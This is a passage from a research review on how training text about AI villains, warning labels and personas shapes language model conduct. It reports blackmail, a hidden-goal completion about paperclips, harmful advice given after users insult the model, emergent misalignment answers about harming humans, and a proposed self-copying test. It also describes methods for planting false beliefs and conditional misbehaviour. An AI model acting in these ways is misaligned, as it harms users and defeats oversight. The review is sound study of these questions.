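Part of the disagreement comes from comparing the effects of good documents with those of bad ones. Anthropic tested only good documents and found a large benefit. Tice and colleagues found the same, but usually much less harm from bad documents, which is compatible with Anthropic's result. Post-training may explain the asymmetry, because it pushes a model towards good behaviour and so would reinforce the effects of good documents and counteract those of bad ones.

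Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training can do this. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares work fairly among qualified crews, or pick whichever crew is cheapest. They trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the fairest choice was also the cheapest. In later cases where the two choices differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

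The researchers then repeated the last stage, changing only 164 of the examples (2%) so that the clerk broke the charter by picking the cheapest crew. The model's rate of following the charter fell to 13%. It could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was still for following rules over making money.

On this evidence, documents can determine what a model does when later training leaves the matter open, but they lose most of their influence when later training conflicts with them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found the same kind of influence in the first case. They trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values.

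OpenAI's result needs a further explanation, because its post-training contained no safety lessons to contradict the documents. Baines and colleagues offer a possible one. In another model, charter documents made a difference of 34% after training on examples, but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, even though the rewards never favoured a cheaper choice over the charter. When they let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may similarly have made OpenAI's models act less on what they had learned about AIs. Anthropic's reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewarded the harmless conduct that the documents described.

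Training documents also sometimes work better when they resemble the test. That fits the fading effects at OpenAI and the weaker results on held-out questions, but Anthropic's stories reduced blackmail without mentioning it. The quality of the documents may make the difference. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks in which training on documents about a well-behaved Gemini, the company's own model, brought no benefit. The early models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After the researchers rewrote the documents to show more clearly what Gemini did and why, training on them improved behaviour in most of their tests.

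Accounts of AI misconduct can even help if they tie the misconduct to special circumstances rather than implying that AIs misbehave in general. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a model on accounts of AIs that misbehave only in a specially marked mode. They then trained it to give dangerous advice in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the accounts. The method worked at one model size but not reliably at a smaller or a larger one.

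Anthropic's explanation doesn't easily account for one result from OpenAI's models. The copy trained on misaligned AIs blackmailed less than the copy with no added documents. If models draw on science fiction where safety training has left a gap, these models should have been especially susceptible to it, because they had no safety training. Perhaps web text already contains so many AI villains that a few hundred million more tokens hardly change a model's predictions about how AIs behave, while well-behaved AIs are rare enough that 14 million tokens about them can. That would also fit the small rise that Tice and colleagues found when they spread misaligned-AI documents throughout training. It doesn't fit the large rise they found when they added a tenth as many at the end, so the order of the training texts must matter as well as the number of villains in them.

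## Does labelling conduct as fictional or wrong stop a model from adopting it?

People who watch *2001* know that HAL 9000 is invented and that killing the crew was wrong, which limits what they take from the film. Similarly, few of the Tanzanians who listened to *Twende na Wakati* took Mkwaju as a role model. Much of the writing about malevolent AI is also labelled as fiction or presents the conduct as wrong, since publishers sell novels as novels and safety researchers describe deceptive AIs in order to prevent them. Such writing should do little harm if models learn from these labels, but if they don't, a warning about AI deception might teach a model to deceive.

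The most thorough experiments are about false beliefs, which are easier to score than conduct.

### Ed Sheeran's gold medal

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) used six made-up claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. About 10,000 synthetic documents were produced for each claim, all treating it as true. In some of the Sheeran documents, Reddit users argue about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

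The researchers then added several sentences before and after each document saying it was false. One notice includes the words "No reader should treat any part of the narrative as an actual account". For each claim, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the documents about that claim, then asked it 50 questions about the claim. Some questions tested whether the model was only repeating a phrase. "Belief" here means that the model answers as if the claim were true.

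| What the model received | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

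The warnings lowered belief by less than four points, and adding more of them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Telling the model who really won the race lowered belief more, but a good deal remained, especially in the more plausible claims. Mayne and colleagues found the same effect in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Labelling the story as fiction didn't prevent belief either. In a smaller Qwen model, belief in the claim rose from 12% to above 97% after training on documents with a fiction label. It rose just as much when the documents gave the claim a 3% chance of being true.

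Penman (2026), an independent researcher, got a similar result with a much smaller model. In *Epistemic Goggles*, models trained on documents with fiction notices recognised the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. On the Sheeran claim, the model resisted the falsehood in 22% of answers whether or not its training documents carried the notices.

### Reading a warning and training on one

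The model rejected most of the claims when the documents were in its prompt, which shows that it could understand the warnings. A prompt leaves the model's weights (its learned parameters) unchanged, and the model can refer back to the warning while it answers. Training changes the weights, and the model later answers without the document, retaining only what helped it predict the text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false claims, either in a prompt or through training, without warning that the claims were false. A model that got a claim in its prompt generally used it in related tasks, but often gave it up when another model argued against it. A model trained on 40,000 documents about the claim usually defended it, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used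 that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the error in a text.

Models also keep better track of a claim's source when the claim is in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in an ordinary model's prompt. On simple questions, the model treated them as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. When it did go along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. Training can weaken this separation between a model's own knowledge and claims in its prompt. The 9% rose to 86% after the model was trained on documents about 10,000 other false facts, each with its fact in the prompt.

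A model can fail to account for a "not" even when it is in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For instance, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

Warnings failed even when they surrounded every relevant sentence. The reason Penman suggests, that a warning has little effect because it makes up a small part of a long document, therefore can't be the main one. A better explanation is that training rewards the model for predicting every word of the Sheeran story, and the model does this better if it learns what the 10,000 documents have in common, which is that he won. It can also learn to predict the warnings without connecting them to the story.

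"Ed Sheeran did not win" is different because the denial is part of the sentence the model has to predict. A model that had learned that he won would predict that sentence badly. *How language models process negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It found that models mostly represent a negated phrase internally as a single idea, so that "not gas" brings up liquids and solids. But it studied how models read negations, not how they learn from them.

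A model can partly absorb a claim even when the same sentence denies it. The 7% belief rate in the table comes from models trained on documents saying that Brennan Holloway, a man the researchers invented, is not a dentist. The models denied that he was a dentist when asked an open question, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the models to predict words about dentistry.

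Two further experiments suggest that believing the claim is the easiest way for a model to predict the documents, but not the only way. In one, the researchers put a summary of the claim before each document and didn't train the model to predict the summary. The model then didn't adopt the belief at all, probably because it could look up the claim instead of remembering it. The researchers left this short test out of the paper.

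In the other, they trained a model on documents about a made-up eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, all with repeated warnings, and on answers to 150 questions that didn't support the claim. The model learned to predict the documents as well as before while denying that the eruption had happened. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model quickly went back to believing the claim. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have a bias towards treating such claims as true, but they don't know where it comes from.

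### From beliefs to conduct

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models adopt bad conduct as well as false beliefs, such as that Ed Sheeran is a sprinter. They trained models on conversations in which an AI assistant behaves badly. Each document began with a warning that included the sentence "The model should not produce responses like this."

One model, Qwen3-30B, was trained on conversations that included a warning, and it misbehaved about as often as a copy trained on the same conversations without the warning. The effect was strongest on questions like those in the training conversations, and Mayne and colleagues did not see it in all models. The experiment shows that a model can adopt conduct its training text forbids, but the evidence that models generally do so is much weaker than the evidence about false beliefs.

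*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested the same idea with computer code. The study trained copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on code with security holes, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. Some copies got the insecure code as if it were good, and others got it with labels such as "DO NOT USE". The researcher then asked the copies for ordinary programs and counted how often they wrote insecure code.

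| Training text | Insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code, with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of security holes, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as stories about hacking | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings clearly failed to prevent the model from learning to write insecure code. But Enkhbayar also treats warned and unwarned training as equivalent because the difference between them was not statistically significant. All the percentages in the table are consistent with 30 programs per condition. If that was the sample size, the warnings could have cut the rate of insecure code by more than 20 percentage points without the study detecting it.

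The model trained on warnings reproduced the warning in every output. It had learned to write "DO NOT USE" followed by bad code, even when someone asked for a working program. The model still adopted the conduct, although a user who saw the label would at least know not to run the code.

Enkhbayar also found that a second small model had similar internal activity when it wrote insecure code with and without a warning, and took this as a sign that the model can't distinguish describing a fault from committing it. But the model was writing the same sort of code in both cases, so much of the activity would probably match even if the model understood the warning.

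The stories about hacking are closer to tales of AI villains, and they had little or no effect. The rise from 16.7% to 23.3% would be two more insecure programs out of 30. The stories contained no code to copy, so a model may learn much less from a story that only mentions misconduct than from one that demonstrates it. This is one researcher's study of models with three billion parameters or fewer, so larger models might respond differently to the labels.

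### Giving the label a meaning

A label might work better if the model had already learned what it means. O'Brien and colleagues used midtraining documents that confined AI misconduct to a special mode, and they named the mode with an invented word so that its only associations would come from the documents. In one document, a user complains of jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher's note then explains that the AI would normally have told the user to get emergency help.

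Researchers later trained the model on dangerous advice, using a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) to tell it that it was in this mode. Outside the mode, it gave dangerous advice less often than a model without the special midtraining. It also misbehaved less on broader tests, such as questions about its goals (17% against 41%). It still picked up harmless habits from the same training, such as answering in German.

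Putting the word in the system prompt without the midtraining had no effect, so the model had to learn the word's meaning first. But the specific meaning seems to matter less than the researchers intended. Models trained on documents saying that an AI in this mode relates everything to baking, or to the Golden Gate Bridge, also misbehaved less than the baseline, though the reduction was smaller.

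The misconduct also appeared outside the special mode. When a system prompt said that the assistant was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, dangerous advice rose from 21% to 51%. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43%. Adding more documents did not always help. In a separate set of runs, the rate of dangerous advice was 26% with 300 million tokens of documents and 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest Negation Neglect as a possible reason, though they did not test it. Every document both shows misconduct and restricts it to the special mode, and the model may learn more from the misconduct than from the restriction.

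A simpler method worked at least as well. While training another model on dangerous advice, the researchers told it that it was an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, then removed the instruction for the tests. This model gave less dangerous advice than the one that learned the invented word, and did about as well on the broader tests.

This instruction helps where "do not respond like this" can fail, possibly because it explains the bad advice. The model can learn to link the advice to the instruction without changing how it behaves when the instruction is absent. A warning labels the conduct as wrong but gives no reason why an assistant would be doing it. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of label directly on the same conversations.

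Penman's method changes how the model learns from a text, rather than the text itself. Small additional networks adjust each update to the model's weights. Penman trained them to push the model towards the answers it gives when it has the document in its prompt and can identify it as fiction. Afterwards, models trained on new, unlabelled documents identified the content as fictional about 91% of the time. Penman tested this only on factual claims and on one model with eight billion parameters, so we don't know whether it would stop a model from adopting conduct.

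### Why don't models believe in Harry Potter?

The main objection to Negation Neglect is that models have trained on a great deal of fiction and plainly distinguish it from fact. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. If training ignored every sign that a text was invented, that probability should have been much higher.

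Mayne and colleagues reply that, besides the novels, the model learns from many documents that say directly that Harry Potter is a character in books and films. Such statements are closer to "did not win" than to a warning at the top of a page. One of the researchers recalls an experiment, also left out of the paper, in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the most outlandish claims ended up near zero.

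They also suggest, with less confidence, that a model needs an existing fictional world to put a claim in. A new fact about wizards fits easily into Harry Potter, but there is no such world for a fact about Ed Sheeran. In one test, a model was trained on reports, with no warning attached, that an earthquake had destroyed San Francisco in 2023. It sometimes recalled the event and then dismissed it as the plot of the disaster film *San Andreas*.

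Nutter and colleagues found another reason the experiments might not reflect pretraining. They fine-tuned the finished chat model on synthetic documents about AIs with odd habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, yet the model's estimate of the probability that he is real rose from 1% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on documents about a single false fact damaged its ability to tell real things from invented ones. Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned finished models too, so some of what they observed may be damage of this kind.

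The damage was much smaller when Nutter and colleagues added the documents during midtraining and did the post-training afterwards. The model's belief in unrelated made-up things was about five points higher than a comparison model's. But it still rated the things invented in the documents as about 95% likely to be real. Those documents had no fiction labels, so we can't tell whether a label would have worked at that stage.

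Labels might well work differently in pretraining. Pretraining data mixes the Sheeran story with reports that the sprinter Noah Lyles won the race, and a model that treated the story as true in every context would predict those reports badly. Learning which texts are fiction would therefore improve its predictions. Mayne and colleagues looked for evidence in retracted scientific papers, which usually carry a notice at the top. In rough early checks, they found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusions but reported the retraction when asked about the paper itself. However, the models may also have been trained on copies from before the retraction, without the notice.

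To settle the question, researchers would have to train models from scratch, as Tice and colleagues did, and mix a small proportion of new stories into ordinary text. In one story, for example, an AI might hide a copy of itself in an office printer. One model would get the story with no label, a second with a notice that it is fiction, and a third with a narrator who condemns the AI. A fourth would get the unlabelled story and separate reviews that discuss it as a novel, and a fifth would get no story. After giving every model the same post-training, the researchers would ask each one whether the event happened, and then give it an opportunity to copy itself somewhere it shouldn't.

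If reviews alone stopped a model from adopting a villain's conduct, it would be fairly safe to train on stories about famous villains such as HAL 9000, because so many people have written about them as fiction. Obscure stories that nobody has reviewed would be riskier.

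## Which characters does a model take after, and can it play a villain without becoming one?

A model trained on a story about a villain has to learn to predict every character in it. For example, a model trained on the script of *2001* learns how both a murderous computer and astronauts talk. The effect on the Assistant, the character the model presents to users, depends on how the model connects it with the characters in its training text.

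*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes one theory of this connection. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting what people will write or do requires some grasp of what they are like. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. In this theory, the model is like an author, and the Assistant is like a character in its book.

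As evidence, they describe a test in which someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model finished the sentence with "making paperclips". Claude's training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but an AI that wants to make as many as possible is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. This looks like the gap-filling that Turner described.

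### Bees and crows

*Story Imprinting* tested which characters influence the Assistant most. The researchers had language models write 8,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. The helper is kind and useful in half the stories, and dismissive and useless in the rest. In some stories of both types, the person asking tells the helper not to do something, such as edit a draft. The kind helper then abruptly starts talking about bees, and the dismissive one about crows.

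The researchers deliberately chose pointless quirks. An assistant has no ordinary reason to mention bees when someone asks it not to edit a draft, so if it does, it probably learned the habit from the kind helpers. The researchers also trained on a second set of stories with the quirks swapped, in case one quirk was easier to learn than the other.

Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese chat model, was trained on the stories and then tested in ordinary conversations unrelated to fiction. When the user told the Assistant not to do something, it showed the kind helper's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive helper's about 10%. The kind helper also had more influence than four other rivals, including a sarcastic one. The closest rival was a polite character who asks for help instead of giving it, whose quirk appeared about 20% of the time, compared with about 30% for the kind helper's.

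The researchers call this the affinity effect. When a system prompt told the Assistant to be dismissive, the preference reversed, and the Assistant showed the dismissive helper's quirk more often. The model had therefore learned both quirks and which kind of person has each.

A model can pick up a character's preferences as well as its habits. In another set of stories, the helpers always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they either loved or hated the work. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, the Assistant picked the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after training on stories whose helpers loved the work, 43% after stories with neutral narration, and 16% after stories whose helpers hated it.

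Some resemblances that matter are hard to guess. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name on a sweatshirt or cup, and filled in the names last. The Assistant picked up quirks from helpers linked to universities like Yale 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers linked to less prestigious ones. Nobody trained the Assistant to identify as a Yale graduate, but the model may associate it with one because the Assistant knows a lot about technical subjects.

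These results don't fit easily with the persona selection model. Stories about people called Marco and Mai contain no information about who the Assistant is, and talking about bees in response to "don't" isn't characteristic of any familiar type of person. The researchers suggest a simpler process, in which the model tends to produce whatever came next in the stories if its internal state during a chat resembles its state at the same point in the stories.

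### Helpers who turn harmful

A model can also pick up misconduct this way. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives good advice until the other person becomes insulting, then switches to subtly harmful advice while staying friendly.

The researchers then tested the model on new topics. In one conversation, a user asked about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, and the Assistant gave safe advice. After the user insulted it, the Assistant recommended bypassing the breaker. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones, so a safety test with only polite users would have missed the problem. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users, so 100 stories had made a large difference.

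An outwardly helpful wrongdoer may therefore influence a model more than an obvious villain, because a character who is courteous, well informed and usually right has more in common with the Assistant than one who is openly contemptuous. The evidence is indirect, as no experiment compared how much harm models learn from the two kinds of character. One of the rivals in the quirk experiments was a saboteur who only seemed helpful, and the Assistant took after this character less than after the honest helper. But the gap was smaller than the one between the honest helper and the dismissive character, so seeming helpful may have increased the saboteur's influence.

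The stories were also far more concentrated than anything in ordinary training. When the researchers trained a base model on similar stories mixed with pretraining-like text, much less of the characters' behaviour carried over.

### Playing Darwin

Users also ask models to play characters. This needs no training, and its effects end with the conversation. But the model might still treat the character's beliefs as true while playing the part.

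Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* using historical characters such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false, including that light travels through a substance called the ether. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim.

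The table shows results for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. "Character training" is a longer process that includes training the model on the character's descriptions of itself. The last row is for a model trained on bad medical advice, which can make models malicious in general.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
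| Character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% |

When asked who it was, the model in the first row answered in character 98% of the time. But when challenged, it usually gave up the character's outdated beliefs, often while still talking like the character. Prompting alone also changed what the model said without much changing what it represented as true. The longer character training had a deeper effect, so the difference between playing a part and holding its beliefs seems to be one of degree.

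The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. The classifier may also respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. Although this model showed the largest internal shift, it gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions only 6% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues focused on historical figures rather than villains, so their results only suggest that a model can play a murderer without adopting the murderer's view of the world.

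### Why do models play villains badly?

Language models play villains less convincingly than they play good characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of the time 800 characters from fiction, with a profile and a scene for each. Another language model scored the performances, deducting points for every lapse from the character's personality. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put themselves first but don't set out to hurt anyone.

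The models often replaced manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, she calls him an arrogant fool and he threatens to send her home in pieces. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a tense exchange in which neither character reveals much.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models not to deceive or manipulate. That is plausible, and Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, did worse with villains than their general ability would suggest. But they didn't compare the same model with and without safety training, so they can't rule out that clever schemers are simply difficult to write. Their explanation also fits some of the results for individual traits poorly. Safety training hardly discourages loyalty, yet the 23 villains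 described as loyal lost more points on average than the 154 described as manipulative (3.74 against 3.39).

A model that plays villains badly isn't necessarily safe. The shouting, threatening villain that models default to in fiction also appears when training goes wrong.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers, some about harming or enslaving humans, to questions unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to general bad conduct is called emergent misalignment.

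*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This tool breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or style. They looked for features that had become more active after the bad training, then turned each one up or down. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was also highly active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o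 answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas during pretraining, including villainous ones. In their account, when the model is later trained to predict bad car advice, making a villainous persona more active improves its predictions, because a villain is more likely to give such advice. The model then takes on the rest of the villain's behaviour too.

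After training on only 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned model gave almost no malicious answers. A switch to another character would explain this, because a little evidence that the Assistant was decent might be enough to switch the model back.

It would also explain why training on the same insecure code doesn't produce broad misalignment when the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this with raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. By this account, a model can be trained on a villain's lines without becoming a villain, as long as the training text makes clear that the Assistant is playing a part. The harmful-advice instruction that O'Brien and colleagues used may have worked for the same reason.

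### Do villain stories supply the character?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such personas. They found features in four open models that could cause misalignment, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many of these documents were about villains, domination and manipulation, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites.

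They then trained models on these documents, but this did not reliably cause misalignment. Google's Gemma 3 gave malicious answers at most 4.6% of the time, and at that point about a third of its answers were incoherent. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material raised the rate to 10.4%, with far less incoherence. Training on questions and answers based on random web pages produced a rate of 4.0%.

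The villainous content therefore had an effect of its own, but mainly when it looked like a conversation with an assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant instead of creating a new one. If so, stories about villains could make a later failure possible without causing one by themselves. The study can't confirm this, because the researchers didn't have the models' pretraining data and couldn't test the effect of removing villains from it.

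Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on an evil character's answers with training on wrong advice. The evil character's answers caused far more misalignment but barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test, while wrong advice lowered those scores. A model's character can apparently get worse with little loss of knowledge.

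### A rival explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that bad conduct spreads to questions that resemble the training data and fades as the resemblance decreases. They reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. To test this, they took 822 questions that a model could answer in an evil way. Before any bad training, they measured how closely the model's internal activity on each question matched its activity on the planned training data.

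After training, the models gave the most evil answers to the closest questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose. The researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, which makes the pattern look neater than it would for single questions.

Changing the format of the training data, by rewriting medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%, although the content stayed the same. If bad content simply revealed an evil character, the format shouldn't make so much difference.

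For comparison, Li and colleagues told ordinary models to be evil. On average, these models' evilness had almost no relation to distance (−0.08), whereas models trained on insecure code showed a strong negative one (−0.75). They concluded that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from taking on a persona. But the four prompted models varied widely. In Olmo, the relation was nearly the same for the prompted villain as for the trained one (−0.66 and −0.65), while in Gemma the prompted villain showed a positive relation (+0.69).

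The results are strong evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, but the persona account doesn't require such a switch. A prompt to "be evil" applies to every question, while a persona learned from bad medical advice might appear mainly when someone asks for advice. Wang and colleagues had also found that the kind of misconduct varied with the kind of bad training. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control, and those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice.

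Both explanations could be partly right. Closeness to the training data predicts which questions will get bad answers, but it doesn't explain why training on bad car advice would lead a model to suggest robbing a bank. Personas might explain that. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) raises the possibility that training a model to contradict its own beliefs can itself cause misalignment. It also cites an argument that training finds a broad change in behaviour more easily than a narrow one, which would help explain why bad behaviour spreads to unrelated topics, whether or not a persona is involved.

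### Resemblance in people and in models

People are often more interested in villains who resemble them, and the Assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it. In both cases, the resemblance can be in temperament or social position, without any approval of what the character does.

A viewer who identifies with Walter White shares his fear for an hour and then goes back to her own life. But in the story experiments, the Assistant changed its conduct in later conversations, which is adoption rather than identification. Those experiments don't show that a model shares a character's feelings or goals while it processes the story. Role-play from a prompt is closer to identification in that it is temporary and seems to leave most of what the model represents as true unchanged.

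A viewer hears Walter lie to his wife, but a model in training has to predict the lie, and each correction to its weights makes it slightly better at producing lies like that one. This is more like learning a part than watching a performance, and even people sometimes behave differently after a few minutes of playing a villain in a game. But an actor knows that the part ends with the play, whereas a model can learn only from its training text when the conduct belongs to a character and when it belongs to the Assistant.

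The other difference is that an AI villain and the Assistant are both AIs. Most film villains are human, but so are all their viewers, so a viewer learns very little about whether she is like Walter White from the fact that they are both human. According to the persona selection model, as in Turner's hypothesis, the Assistant should take after the AIs in its training text because it is an AI itself.

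The little direct evidence there is doesn't support giving so much weight to whether a character is an AI. In preliminary tests for *Story Imprinting*, AI characters passed on their traits no more strongly than human ones did. If that holds for villains, HAL's influence on a model might come less from being a computer than from being courteous, expert and at the crew's service until they plan to disconnect him. A kindly doctor who poisons his patients in a detective novel might then have as much influence.
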